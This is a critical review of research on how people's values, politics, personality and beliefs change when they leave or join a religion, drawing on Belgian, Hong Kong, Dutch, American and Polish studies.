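The Belgian study *Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) reports the size of each difference, based on the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire given to 404 adults. It sorted participants by whether their family had given them a religious education and whether they now believed in God. The comparison covered 126 believers with a religious education, 123 nonbelievers with one (the "deconverts") and 123 nonbelievers without one. It left out the other 32 participants, who were converts, because there were too few of them.

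The group averages show how much of the gap between believers and the never-religious the leavers have crossed:

share crossed = (believers − leavers) / (believers − never-religious)

Believers averaged 3.66 for tradition on the six-point scale, leavers 2.36 and the never-religious 2.25. Leavers therefore scored 1.30 points below believers, which is about 92% of the 1.41-point gap between believers and the never-religious. The table gives the same calculation for all ten values, using the averages that Saroglou and colleagues report.

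| Value | Believers | Leavers | Never religious | Share of gap crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 | 92% |
| Self-direction | 4.39 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 91% |
| Achievement | 3.25 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 89% |
| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 | 80% |
| Stimulation | 3.22 | 3.46 | 3.62 | 60% |
| Hedonism | 4.31 | 4.61 | 4.87 | 54% |
| Security | 4.22 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 49% |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 | 42% |
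| Power | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.61 | None (leavers are slightly below believers) |
| Universalism | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.16 | Almost no gap to cross |

People who left a religion are nearly as untraditional as people who never had one, but have moved less than halfway toward them on benevolence. At first sight, this fits the idea that people lose the values that refer to religion and keep their concern for others. The tradition result is solid, because the gap is large and does not depend on age. Part of it may be due to the wording of the tradition items, which mention religion, but leavers have also moved 80% of the way on conformity, whose items don't.

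The 42% figure for benevolence is much less reliable, because the whole gap between believers and the never-religious is 0.19 points, compared with 1.41 for tradition. With groups of this size, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups' benevolence averages by 0.08 or 0.09 points. If the leavers' average were 0.08 higher, they would have crossed none of the gap, and if it were 0.08 lower, they would have crossed 84% of it. All three groups rate benevolence above 5 out of 6, higher than any other value except universalism among the never-religious, which is more informative than the 42%.

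Schwartz's correction for people's average answers also changes the result for benevolence. The averages in the table are uncorrected, but they can be corrected by subtracting each group's average across the 21 items (three for universalism and two for every other value). For tradition, the share crossed falls only from 92% to 89%. For benevolence, the drop disappears, since leavers score 1.34 above their own average and believers 1.32 above theirs, but only because the leavers' low tradition scores pull their average down.

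The groups also differed in age, which complicates the comparison. Believers were 40 years old on average, leavers 32 and the never-religious 25, which puts leavers about 54% of the way from believers to the never-religious. If a value depended only on age and changed steadily with it, leavers would also be about 54% of the way between the other two groups on that value, even if religion had no effect. The figure for hedonism is 54%, and those for security and stimulation are close to it. When Saroglou and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, the groups no longer differed significantly on any of these three values, or on power.

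Tradition and conformity still differed after the adjustment, and the difference in benevolence became clearer. Older participants in this sample put slightly less weight on benevolence, so the believers' age had partly obscured their higher scores on it. Saroglou and colleagues then estimated the separate effects of current belief and a religious education. Tradition and conformity were associated with current belief and had almost no connection with education. For benevolence, education had a coefficient of 0.12 and current belief one of 0.08 (where 0 means no connection), and only the coefficient for education was statistically significant. The two coefficients are too close to show that religious education matters more than current belief, but they are compatible with a small lasting effect of that education.

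The sample was far from representative. Recruitment spread by word of mouth from acquaintances of one of the researchers, about four in five participants were women, and half were students. The definition of "leaver" was also loose enough to include someone whose parents sent them to catechism but who never believed what it taught.

The Belgian results seem to contradict Schwadel and colleagues, who found the clearest residue in tradition, conformity and security. But Belgian leavers still scored 0.11 points above the never-religious on tradition, a difference that is easy to miss with 123 people per group but that a larger study might detect. The studies also defined leavers differently. All the Belgian leavers said they did not believe in God, whereas the American study recorded whether people identified with a religion. Templeton Ideas' *Social psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren on religious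 "dones"* cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of Americans without a religion were absolutely or fairly certain that God exists. People who leave a church but still believe in God have less reason to give up the values that depended on that belief.

### Politics changes more completely

If leavers keep some of a believer's respect for tradition and conformity, they might also stay somewhat politically conservative. Van Tongeren and three co-authors tested this in *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), using eight samples with 11,017 people in total. They considered whether leavers remain fairly conservative, become as liberal as people who were never religious, or react against their past and become even more liberal.

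Petrova (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, reports that six of the samples were one-time surveys, covering a total of 7,089 adults in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. In five of them, leavers were more liberal than believers, and their views were generally close to those of the never-religious. When the researchers pooled all six, leavers were also more liberal than the never-religious.

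The seventh sample was the National Study of Youth and Religion, with 2,071 participants. Young people who had left their religion were politically more liberal than those who had stayed and did not differ significantly from those who had never had one. How long ago they had left made no difference, so there was no sign of a conservative residue that gradually fades. Schwadel and colleagues used the same panel and found a residue in how much people valued tradition and conformity. Young people who have left a religion can therefore value tradition more than their never-religious peers without being more conservative politically, perhaps because the residue in their values is small.

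For the last sample, researchers asked 1,857 adolescents and young adults about religion and politics several times, so they could check which tended to change first. Leaving a religion predicted a later move towards liberal views, while political views did not significantly predict leaving. The order is informative, but something else, such as starting college, could have changed religion first and politics later.

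Politics can also matter before someone leaves. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew survey of 8,937 American adults. Among those who had left their childhood religion, 34% said that its teachings on social and political issues were an extremely or very important reason. Some of them may have disagreed with their church for years while their own political views stayed the same. The 2025 study used only a single question about political orientation, which would not pick up such disagreement.

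Further evidence suggests that some leavers react against their past. *Former Christians express more progressive political views than lifelong nonbelievers* (Petrova, 2026) describes an American study in which former Christians tended to be more liberal than people raised without religion. The difference was closely linked to how threatening they found conservative Christian groups. If this perceived threat explains the difference, their past still affects their politics by pushing them away from what they were taught.

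### How many leavers had a worldview to lose

Some newer evidence goes against the residue hypothesis. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a research poster, reports a survey of 1,304 American adults recruited online in March 2025. They completed the Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire, which asks about moral values that help people live together, including family, heroism and deference. The researchers expected believers to score highest on these three and leavers to show a fading residue. They found no significant differences between believers, leavers and people who had never been religious. On a measure of spiritual well-being, believers reported a smaller gap between their ideals and their lives, but leavers did not differ significantly from the never-religious.

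The moral result counts against the broader idea that religion gives people a distinctive morality that stays with them after they leave. It does not show that leavers lose a residue quickly, because if believers and the never-religious have the same values to begin with, there is no gap for leavers to be in the middle of, as with universalism in Belgium. The result also conflicts with the moral foundations studies, where believers scored higher even on care. The choice of questionnaire may explain this conflict, but no published comparison of these groups has yet given both questionnaires to the same people.

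Only 20% of the leavers in the poster's sample said they had been deeply committed to their religion's beliefs and practices. The other 80% may have gone to services as children, or named a religion on a form, without ever relying on a religious worldview that could collapse when they left.

The Pew survey supports the same conclusion. Among Americans who left their childhood religion and now have none, 51% said that no longer believing its teachings was an extremely or very important reason for leaving. Participants could give several reasons, and 44% said religion wasn't important in their life, while 42% said they had gradually drifted away. Of this group, 53% had left before they turned 18. Among people raised Protestant, 22% of those who now have no religion grew up in an extremely or very religious household, compared with 41% of those who stayed Protestant.

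This affects the residue findings in two ways. First, it makes it more likely that the residue reflects differences that existed before people left their religion. A child from a mildly religious home could grow up somewhat attached to tradition, stop identifying with the religion at 16, and show a residue in a survey at 30, even though their values had not changed.

Second, an average over all leavers can hide changes among the committed ones. Suppose a fifth of the Belgian leavers (about 25 people) had been deeply committed, and their benevolence fell by 0.4 points while everyone else's stayed the same. The average for all leavers would then fall by 0.08 points, which is the difference between Belgian believers and leavers. Nothing suggests this happened, but the study provides no way to distinguish it from a tiny change in every leaver.

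It is unclear whether committed believers keep more or fewer of their values after leaving a religion. They could lose more because more of what they care about depends on the religion. But they have also spent more years practicing it, and the stronger residue among former evangelicals suggests that this can have a stronger lasting effect. In *To Hell With the Devil*, Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) found that even a belief can outlast the worldview it belonged to. In their study of 925 people, those who had left a religion were more likely than the never-religious to believe in hell and the devil, and this was true even of some who no longer believed in God.

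One weakness of the 20% figure is that it relies on people's memory of how committed they used to be. Alper and colleagues raise the same problem about childhood experiences, which people may remember as worse once they have left. Someone who now finds a doctrine absurd may also struggle to believe they ever took it seriously. Researchers can avoid this problem by questioning believers before any of them leave, as psychologists in Hong Kong have done.

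## What changes in the same people before and after they convert or leave

In 2009, C. Harry Hui, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, and his colleagues began an online survey of Chinese people, most of them in Hong Kong, and surveyed the same people again over the following years. During that time, some participants became Christians and others stopped calling themselves Christians.

People who convert may misremember what they were like before. In *Personality change following religious conversion* (2011), Halama and Lačná asked 60 Slovak converts to rate their personality as it was now and as they remembered it before conversion. On average, the converts thought they had become more emotionally stable, extraverted, agreeable and conscientious. In *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (2024), Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues instead used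 a Dutch panel study that had surveyed people before, during and after they converted. They found small declines in emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness. Dutch and Slovak converts may differ, but faulty memory is a likely reason for the conflicting results. Christian converts learn what a conversion story should sound like ("I once was lost, but now am found"), and people who expect to have improved can remember themselves as worse than they were.

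### Forty-six converts in Hong Kong and Macau

*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) reports on 455 people who did not call themselves Christians in the first two surveys. By the last survey, about three years after the first, 46 of them did. The researchers counted only Protestants as Christians. All but two of the converts previously had no religion. The researchers compared the converts with 92 people who remained non-Christians and 92 who were Christians throughout, both groups matched to the converts by gender, age, education and household income. The average age in each group was about 24.

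The converts' personalities changed in the same way as those of the other participants. In all three groups, emotional stability improved over the three years, while extraversion, agreeableness and openness declined. If the researchers had followed only the converts, they might have credited conversion with an improvement in emotional stability that the other young adults also experienced.

The three groups did, however, change differently on five of the ten values in an older Schwartz questionnaire, which asks people to rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives on a nine-point scale from "opposed to my principles" to "of supreme importance". The third column below gives the effect size (partial eta squared), the share of the variation in people's changes that depends on which group they were in.

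| Value | Change among converts | Effect size | Reliability of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Rose | 5.7% | 0.35 |
| Achievement | Fell | 4.0% | 0.70 |
| Benevolence | Rose | 3.8% | 0.83 |
| Power | Little change | 3.5% | 0.74 |
| Conformity | Fell | 3.5% | 0.67 |

These effects are modest, and some of them partly reflect changes in the comparison groups. Converts valued power about as much as before, but people who remained non-Christians came to value it more. Benevolence rose among the converts and fell in both other groups. The test results imply that it rose by about 0.43 standard deviations of individual change among converts and fell by about 0.29 among non-Christians. So roughly two fifths of the gap that opened between them came from people who had not converted. Achievement fell in all three groups, most steeply among the converts.

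With ten values tested, one or two might pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Five passed, which is more than luck would normally produce, but it is hard to say which of the five differences are real. A common precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5%. Only tradition passes, with a probability of about 0.1% that chance alone would produce differences this large. For the other four values, that probability is between 1% and 2%.

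Tradition is also one of the least reliably measured values in the study. This is not a reason to dismiss the rise, because noise usually hides real changes and rarely creates them. But if the items on the scale measure different things, the rise may come from only some of them. The scale also partly measures religion itself, so some of the rise may simply reflect these people's conversion.

Christians usually value conformity more than nonbelievers do, so the researchers predicted that it would rise among converts, but it fell. One passage in their discussion contradicts this result by listing conformity among the values that converts acquired. The researchers suggest that becoming a Christian in a highly secular society requires some willingness to defy expectations, and that conformity would recover once the converts' new Christian friends had influenced them. Chance could also explain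 the fall. In the first survey, the 46 converts scored midway between the Christians and the other non-Christians, although their difference from the latter was not statistically significant. If they scored a little high partly by chance, their average would tend to drop in the next survey whether or not they had converted.

In the same study, future converts did not differ detectably from other non-Christians in personality or values. The clearest predictor of conversion was the belief that there is only one true religion. People who held this belief had about 19 times the odds of becoming Christians. The study had so few converts that it could have missed moderate differences in values, but it doesn't support the idea that converts already had Christian values and then found a church to match.

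### Do Christians' values keep changing?

If a church teaches its members certain values, those values might keep growing after people join. Chan, Lau and colleagues tested this in *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, using data from the same project. The 1,242 Christians and 2,006 nonbelievers in their sample differed on all ten values in 2009, but only 695 of these people completed the survey again in 2012. After the researchers adjusted for each person's 2009 score, being a Christian in 2009 predicted a higher score on tradition three years later and lower scores on self-direction, hedonism and security. It did not significantly predict benevolence or conformity.

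Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that religion may alter these four values. The adjustment makes that less certain, because adjusting for 2009 scores amounts to comparing a Christian and a nonbeliever who had the same score that year. Suppose both scored 4 on tradition, which is typical for Christians in this invented example but high for nonbelievers. The nonbeliever's 4 is more likely to have been a fluke, so in 2012 it will probably drop towards the nonbelievers' average, while there is no such reason to expect the Christian's score to drop. The analysis will then find that being a Christian "raises" tradition, even if neither group has changed. The problem is worst for noisy scales, and the tradition scale's reliability in this sample was 0.37.

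In 2009 Christians scored 1.14 points higher on tradition than nonbelievers of the same age and gender. If the gap was about that large among the 695 people who stayed in the study, the results imply a gap of only about 0.8 points in 2012. The gap seems to have narrowed, perhaps partly because some people had switched groups. The conversion study also found a small decline in tradition among people who were Christians throughout. So there is good evidence that tradition scores rise around the time of a conversion, but little evidence that they keep rising.

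Chan and colleagues also asked the Christians how close they felt to God and how committed they were to helping others and reducing poverty. Among 288 Christians, those who felt closer to God later valued security more and self-direction less than their earlier scores would have predicted. Those more committed to helping others later valued security less and self-direction more than predicted. Religion evidently does not change everyone's values in the same way. Valuing benevolence also predicted later increases in both closeness to God and commitment to helping others, so some of the link between religion and benevolence may exist because kind believers become more devout.

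### The same measurements on people who leave

In *Psychological changes during faith exit*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left their faith within three years. The leavers' values mostly changed in the same way as those of the Christians who stayed, except that stimulation, the value placed on excitement and novelty, rose more among those who left.

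The leavers also lost more of their belief that religion is good for people and society, and they came to believe more strongly in "fate control", the idea that fate determines events but people can influence it, for instance through magic. About 82% of the leavers now called themselves nonbelievers, according to Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, but on average they had not given up belief in supernatural forces. Belief in fate may have partly replaced their belief in God.

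Benevolence and tradition changed no differently among the people who left Christianity than among those who stayed. If deconversion preserved concern for other people but weakened attachment to religious custom, tradition should have fallen among the leavers while benevolence held up. Jarrett reports that the leavers already differed at the start of the study, when everyone still identified as a Christian, which likely explains the result. They put less weight on tradition, conformity and benevolence than the others did, and more on self-direction, hedonism and power. Researchers who surveyed people only at the end could easily have mistaken these differences for effects of leaving.

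In an earlier, shorter study, *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians' Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness*, Hui, Lau and colleagues (2015) surveyed 932 Christians three times over about a year, during which 52 left the faith. Tradition was the only value that remained in their first statistical model. To avoid circularity, they removed it and repeated the analysis. In the second model, each extra point on self-direction was associated with nearly three times the odds of leaving, and each extra point on power or stimulation with about twice the odds.

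Church attendance and student status mattered more. Christians who had not been to church in the four weeks before the first survey had about nine times the odds of leaving, and full-time students had about seven times the odds. About 11% of the Christian students no longer called themselves Christians a year later. The sample included too few young Christians who were not students to show whether university or being young explained the students' higher odds.

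The survey probably missed many leavers. Of 2,331 Christians who gave usable answers at first, 1,399 did not complete all three rounds. People who dropped out by the third round resembled the leavers in that they had been more likely to skip church and scored lower on tradition and benevolence and higher on power. If people who leave a church also tend to abandon long questionnaires about religion, the survey may have lost those whose values changed most.

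### Personality and well-being in larger panels

Other long-running surveys have more participants, but the main studies that use them to follow people joining and leaving religions are about personality. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) followed personality over nine years in one of these surveys, the New Zealand one in which people usually kept volunteering after they gave up religion. According to a summary on Patheos, a website about religion, converts showed no change before their conversion, but afterwards became more conscientious, neurotic, honest and humble. People who left also became more honest and humble, and less agreeable, but these changes began before they left.

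The Dutch panel covered about 20,000 adults in 11 waves, of whom 181 converted to Christianity and 450 left it. As people approached conversion, they prayed more and attended more services, but their belief in God did not increase. Leavers' beliefs and practices declined before, during and after they left. Their agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness also declined around the time they left. The fall in openness is surprising, because leavers in Hong Kong came to value novelty more. Bleidorn and colleagues describe the psychological changes as generally small for both converts and leavers.

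In the Netherlands, average well-being did not change among either converts or leavers. In Hong Kong, the converts' anxiety and stress fell more sharply than those of the comparison groups. But the converts had started out more anxious than other non-Christians, so their anxiety may partly have been returning to normal. About half of the Hong Kong leavers at first became less depressed and anxious, and the rest became more so. Those who had a poor quality of life before leaving were more likely to get worse. The unchanged Dutch averages could hide the same split.

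A newer study with a much longer time frame, Chen and Streib's (2026) *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, followed 502 people in Germany and the United States, with measurements from about eight years before and eight years after deconversion. At the first measurement, people who would later leave were already less religious than those who stayed, less convinced that their religion's texts and teachings were true, and more open to experience. Of the many possible consequences the researchers tested, including changes in well-being and in concern for the next generation, they identified two. Leavers became less extraverted and more fond of hard thinking.

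### Why joining appears to change more than leaving

If we count only changes in participants' own scores, conversion in Hong Kong went with changes in four values, and leaving with a distinctive change in one. Hui and colleagues concluded that leaving is not "merely a reversal" of conversion. This contrast is tentative because it comes from two separate studies, neither of which compared joining with leaving directly. The Dutch panel, which included both people who joined and people who left, found small changes in three personality traits for each group.

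Low statistical power is unlikely to explain why the study of leavers found few changes, because it was larger than the study of converts. By a rough calculation, comparing 46 converts with 92 other people will usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation, while comparing 188 leavers with 444 stayers will usually detect one of about a quarter. On benevolence, converts and non-Christians moved apart by about 0.7 standard deviations. If leavers and stayers had moved apart by even half as much, the study of leavers would very probably have detected it.

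The small sample may still exaggerate the asymmetry between converting and leaving by inflating the effects of conversion. A study with 46 converts can reliably detect only large differences, so the differences it finds significant are often overestimates. The true effects of conversion on achievement, conformity and perhaps benevolence may be smaller than reported, and closer to what happens when people leave.

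Timing is a better explanation. The converts started out with much the same values as other non-Christians, so any change had a good chance of showing up in the surveys. The leavers' values already differed in the first survey. They may have drifted beforehand, as Phelps-Roper's sympathies did, and Hui and colleagues think the changes might have begun long before the exit. The New Zealand results fit this, since personality changed after people joined but before they left. Joining and leaving could then involve similar amounts of change, and differ mainly in whether it comes before or after the person adopts a new label.

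However, the leavers may have been different all along. Chen and Streib found that they were less religious eight years before they left, which would be a very long time to drift away. A teenager who never cared much for tradition, joined a church with school friends and left at 20 would look the same in these surveys as a devout believer whose values had slowly changed. Only measurements that start in childhood, or at least well before the doubts, could tell them apart.

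The short, three-year follow-up would explain the asymmetry only if people unlearn old values more slowly than they learn new ones. Someone who left just before the last survey had hardly any time to change, but the same was true of the converts, and their values had changed by then. Slower unlearning is possible, but Chen and Streib identified few consequences of leaving even after about eight years, although they did not use Schwartz's questionnaire.

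Many leavers may also have been only weakly committed before they left. Not attending church was the strongest predictor of leaving in Hong Kong, and only 13% of the Christians who did not attend had been baptized, compared with 70% of those who did. If only a fifth of the leavers had been deeply committed, as in the American sample, the exit study could have missed a change of one standard deviation in that group.

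In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* (2025), deconversion was associated with higher anxiety, most strongly among adolescents for whom religion had been very important. There was no such link among those for whom it had been unimportant. The association weakened over time. No comparable study has yet tracked values separately in committed and uncommitted leavers.

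Leaving an organization also doesn't always mean giving up what it taught. Researchers at Bielefeld University studied people in Germany and the United States who had left a religious group without joining another. About two fifths in each country kept practicing their religion privately, while 59% of the Germans and 36% of the Americans wanted to live without religion. So some leavers in panel studies have probably changed their membership more than their beliefs about what exists.

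The last explanation is that a convert gains a congregation that meets every week, praises certain values and notices when members ignore them. A person who leaves a church for no religion usually has no equivalent group to teach them new values. Chan and colleagues cite research on other life changes that fits this explanation. Migrants, whose whole surroundings changed, took on new values, while people who started a new career had mostly chosen it because it suited their existing values.

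This would explain why converts came to resemble other Christians in tradition and benevolence. It explains conformity less well, because Christians value conformity more than nonbelievers do, yet the converts' scores moved away from those of other Christians. Hui's team accounts for this by proposing that new converts must first resist the society around them, but nobody has tested that idea.

If this explanation is right, leavers should also change more when they enter a new environment with strong views. The shift towards liberal views in *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* may be an example, because many of the young people studied were at an age when people start college and make new friends. So the effects of leaving are not always small, and the small effects found in Hong Kong apply only to what those questionnaires measured.

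A direct test would compare people who leave one religion for another with people who leave religion altogether. Both groups lose their old community, but only the first gains a new one that teaches values. This comparison wasn't possible in the Hong Kong exit study because only a few of its 188 leavers became Catholics, Buddhists or Taoists.

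## How a religious worldview comes apart and what takes its place

A panel survey can record that someone was a Christian in 2009 and no longer was in 2012, but it reveals little about what happened in between. To learn about that, researchers rely mostly on interviews. Heinz Streib, who worked with Chen on the long-term study of leavers in Germany and the United States, began collecting interviews with colleagues in 2002. According to Bielefeld University's *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion*, the researchers first found people who had left a religious group and then looked for ten people who still belonged to it, to compare the leavers with those who had stayed. Questionnaires were completed by 129 leavers and 1,067 members. A hundred leavers also gave long interviews, which began with an open question about their lives before and after they left.

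The results came out as a book in 2009. About ten years after the original study, the researchers tried to interview everyone again and reached 53 people, then 39 after another three years. According to Bielefeld University's *New Book*, the follow-up book draws on 45 repeat interviews and follows ten people in detail. The biographies are rich but too few to show what is typical. The first phase of the project also concentrated on fundamentalist groups and new religious movements, so stormy departures are probably overrepresented in the material.

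### What starts it

Barbour found four features of deconversion in autobiographies: intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and leaving the community. Streib (2012), in *Deconversion*, adds the loss of particular religious experiences, such as a sense of God's presence. He also uses these five elements to decide whether a life story counts as a deconversion, so we learn little from finding them in such stories.

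Streib uses a 2009 Pew survey that questioned 2,867 Americans about changing religion to find out which motives are common. People mainly said they left because their spiritual needs were unmet, they had stopped believing the teachings, or they had gradually drifted away. In their own words, they also complained about institutions, practices and people. Streib interprets these answers as mostly intellectual doubt and moral criticism. He is probably right about doubt, but a complaint about a church may express moral outrage or just boredom with the services.

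Weak ties to a religion matter too. Someone with few friends at church has less to lose by taking a doubt seriously. Pummerer, Reinhardt and Nielsen (2025), in *Leaving the Catholic Church*, surveyed 583 people once and another 271 repeatedly. Intentions to leave were stronger among people who felt less solidarity with the Church, were less satisfied with it, or saw it as less central to who they were. Chen and Streib also found that people whose relationships with others were poorer were more likely to leave a religion later.

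### Moral criticism

In moral criticism, a person uses a value they already hold, often one the religion taught, to reject the religion. This can begin while they still believe in God, before losing that belief could weaken the values that depend on it. Phelps-Roper still believed in Westboro's God when a famine in Somalia made her cry, and her compassion led her to ask what was wrong with the church.

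Some believers even judge churches by a standard from scripture. Ariane Kovac spent two years studying Churchome, an evangelical megachurch in Seattle and Los Angeles that appeals to people who are unhappy with other evangelical churches. In *Deconverted Hearts in a Deconverted Church* (Kovac, 2024), she describes two members who judged churches by a line from the Sermon on the Mount, "by their fruits you will know them". One thought that Churchome visibly bore fruit. The other was glad that it had dropped some "old ideologies" that did not bear fruit.

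But the standard does not have to come from the religion. Streib's definition of moral criticism, reprinted on the blog Debunking Christianity (2006), includes applying "a new level of moral judgement". For example, a student might learn at college to care about gender equality and then condemn her church for excluding women from the priesthood. Her values changed before her worldview did, but the value she applies did not come from that worldview.

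Questionnaires can make people's reasons even harder to distinguish. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* measures moral criticism partly with the statement that religious moral principles seem more and more impractical. A teenager who agrees may object to the Church's principles on moral grounds or may find them inconvenient.

In Hong Kong, Christians who later left the faith already had different values from other Christians before they left, as we would expect if moral criticism often drives people out. But they put less weight on benevolence and more on hedonism and power, so they don't look like people who left out of compassion. Departures like Phelps-Roper's may be more common among people who write memoirs than among leavers in general.

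### Dividing the process into stages

The best-known account of how people leave comes from the sociologist Helen Ebaugh, a former nun. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), she interviewed 185 people who had left many kinds of roles, including former nuns, doctors, spouses and convicts. In her account, people first doubt the role, then look for and weigh alternatives, then reach a turning point, and finally build an identity as an "ex". The old role remains part of how they see themselves and how others treat them. *Can a case be made for "unlearning" in the study of religions?* (Knott, 2024) quotes one of Ebaugh's former nuns, for whom moving on meant that her past had "become incorporated in who I now am".

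Ebaugh found much the same sequence in people who had left a profession or a marriage, so it cannot depend on losing a worldview. It describes how people give up a role that others recognize. Someone who loses their faith but tells nobody may go through the doubts without becoming an "ex" in her sense.

Murphy's *Understanding Deconversion* (2026) proposes a "systemic stage model" that deals with worldviews directly. The model starts with a crisis, after which some people explore other answers to questions about existence. This exploration can end in several ways. Those who cannot reconcile the conflict within their religious group deconvert, and the resolution often has lasting consequences for them and for others.

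Streib lists several ways people leave a religious group. They may give up religion altogether, keep their faith in private, or take up new beliefs without joining another group. Others may move to a group that is similar, stricter, or more at ease with the surrounding society.

Murphy interviewed 20 former Jehovah's Witnesses in the UK. They had left after doubts, social experiences and conflicts over identity built up, usually slowly and painfully. The model draws on these interviews and on the wider academic literature. Because all 20 had left, the interviews cannot show how often people go through a similar crisis and stay, or why some stay and others leave. A study of these questions would have to include members who had considered leaving but stayed.

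Other writers count the stages differently. Furches (2026), in *Switching Sides*, finds six between publicly identifying as a Christian and publicly identifying as an atheist. David Ames, a former Christian who runs the website Graceful Atheist, lists ten based on his own experience. The number seems to depend a good deal on where each writer divides one stage from the next. Ames says that the steps repeat and vary from person to person.

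People may also make their past sound tidier when they talk about it. One of Kovac's interviewees, whom she calls Rachel, started talking before Kovac could ask a question and went on for almost an hour. Rachel called the story her "testimony", and it followed the usual pattern of an evangelical conversion story, in which troubles lead to a discovery that solves them. A story like this will seem to have stages even if the events did not.

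### Fear and anxiety along the way

The period between first doubts and a settled new outlook can be lonely. Knott describes a study in which Simon Cottee interviewed 35 former Muslims in the United States, Canada and the UK. Many had rarely shared their doubts with anyone, and some exhausted themselves arguing inwardly over what was permitted and what was forbidden. All of them eventually renounced the Muslim profession of faith, at least in private. For many, eating pork was the point of no return. After leaving, they felt relief and excitement, but also guilt, anger and anxiety. Some still pretended to pray or fast in front of their families.

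For *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, Michał Grupa and Beata Zarzycka began by interviewing five former Catholics aged 15 to 18. All five remembered intense distress at first, often because they feared God's punishment or rejection by people they knew. Four said the distress had eased with time. One boy noticed that nothing terrible had happened to him since he left, and began to wonder how much influence God had on people's lives.

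The researchers then gave questionnaires to 602 secondary school pupils in central Poland, whose average age was 14.5, and repeated them six months and a year later. Only 268 pupils completed all three rounds. The questionnaires asked pupils how far they had moved away from their faith over the past year, how anxious they generally were, and how central religion was to them. Pupils who had moved further from their faith tended to be more anxious, with a correlation of 0.31 in the first round, 0.27 in the second and 0.19 in the third.

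Grupa and Zarzycka conclude that the link between deconversion and anxiety weakens as young people adapt, but this is uncertain. In their main analysis, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance alone about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

A more serious problem is that pupils' anxiety scores in the first round barely correlated with their scores in the second (0.13) or third (−0.02). The questionnaire is supposed to measure a lasting tendency, so pupils who scored high in one round should usually have scored high in the next. Even the German students' noisy benevolence scores were far more stable. Some questionnaires may have been matched to the wrong pupils. Whatever the reason, the study is best treated as three separate snapshots, because it cannot show how any particular pupil's anxiety changed.

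The link within each round could still be real, because each pupil answered both sets of questions at the same time. But it does not show whether losing faith makes teenagers anxious or anxious teenagers doubt more. The link was stronger among pupils for whom religion was central. The questions about centrality were about the present, so a pupil who scored high on both centrality and loss of faith was moving away from a faith that still mattered to them. This fits the interviews, in which one girl said that the idea of going to hell for leaving the Church had stuck with her.

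### Two theories of meaning

To explain this distress, Grupa and Zarzycka cite *Making sense of the meaning literature* (2010), the psychologist Crystal Park's review of research on how people cope with stressful events. Park distinguishes a person's global meaning (their general beliefs, goals and sense of purpose) from the meaning they give a particular event. People feel distress when the two conflict. They can reduce it by reinterpreting the event or by changing their global meaning. Stenmark's Eve, whose young brother died, could have decided that God had a hidden reason for his death. Instead, she stopped believing that God has a plan for each person.

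Park's theory describes these options, but it does not predict which one a person will take or which beliefs will replace the old ones. *The Meaning Maintenance Model* (2006), by the psychologists Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs, makes the bolder prediction that people whose framework is threatened will hold more firmly to another, even one unrelated to the threat. Someone who loses their faith might then become more committed to a political cause or to their country.

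Proulx and Heine tested the idea in *The Case of the Transmogrifying Experimenter* (2008) by replacing the experimenter partway through the session with a different woman in identical clothes. Participants who did not consciously notice the switch set a higher bail for a woman arrested for prostitution than participants whose experimenter stayed the same. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the switch had unsettled people, who compensated by affirming a moral belief. The effect disappeared in participants who had taken a placebo they believed would make them feel aroused, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease. In a later experiment, people who had read an absurd story by Franz Kafka became better at detecting hidden patterns in strings of letters.

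The most informative replication tested a related effect, that reminders of death make people defend their own culture. Heine and colleagues count such reminders among the threats to meaning, and earlier experiments had suggested the effect. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), 17 laboratories repeated one of these experiments with 1,550 participants. Americans who had written about their own death did not show the predicted stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. This does not refute the experiment with the switched experimenter, but it weakens a line of research that the model relied on.

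The Hong Kong study of people who left their religion offers a rough test of the model outside the laboratory. The leavers believed more strongly in fate, as the model would predict. But stimulation was the only value that rose distinctively among them, and a taste for novelty is not an obvious framework to hold on to. Still, reactions that psychologists measure within an hour may be weak evidence about a change that takes years.

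### Where people end up

Streib's group found that the outcome depends partly on what people wanted from religion. The researchers distinguished four types of leavers. Some are young people who grew up in a tradition, found it restrictive and wanted to decide for themselves. Others joined a strict group when young and left disappointed, sometimes after decades, or were thrown out. A third type leaves a mainstream church because it offers too little moral and ritual structure, and typically joins a stricter group. The last are older people who have tried one or more traditions and are still searching, usually for a more liberal one. The researchers derived these types from interviews, so it is unclear from this work how common each type is among leavers in general.

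Many leavers keep some belief in the supernatural. Streib analyzed a 2008 survey of the general population in the United States and Germany. It included roughly 150 Americans and 230 Germans who had belonged to a religion as children and no longer did. About 47% of these Americans and 17% of these Germans said they considered themselves spiritual but did not follow a religion. Another 41% of the Americans and 75% of the Germans said they neither followed a religion nor considered themselves spiritual, and the rest said they still followed one. People who leave the same kind of institution can therefore end up with quite different beliefs about what exists, and the country they live in seems to matter.

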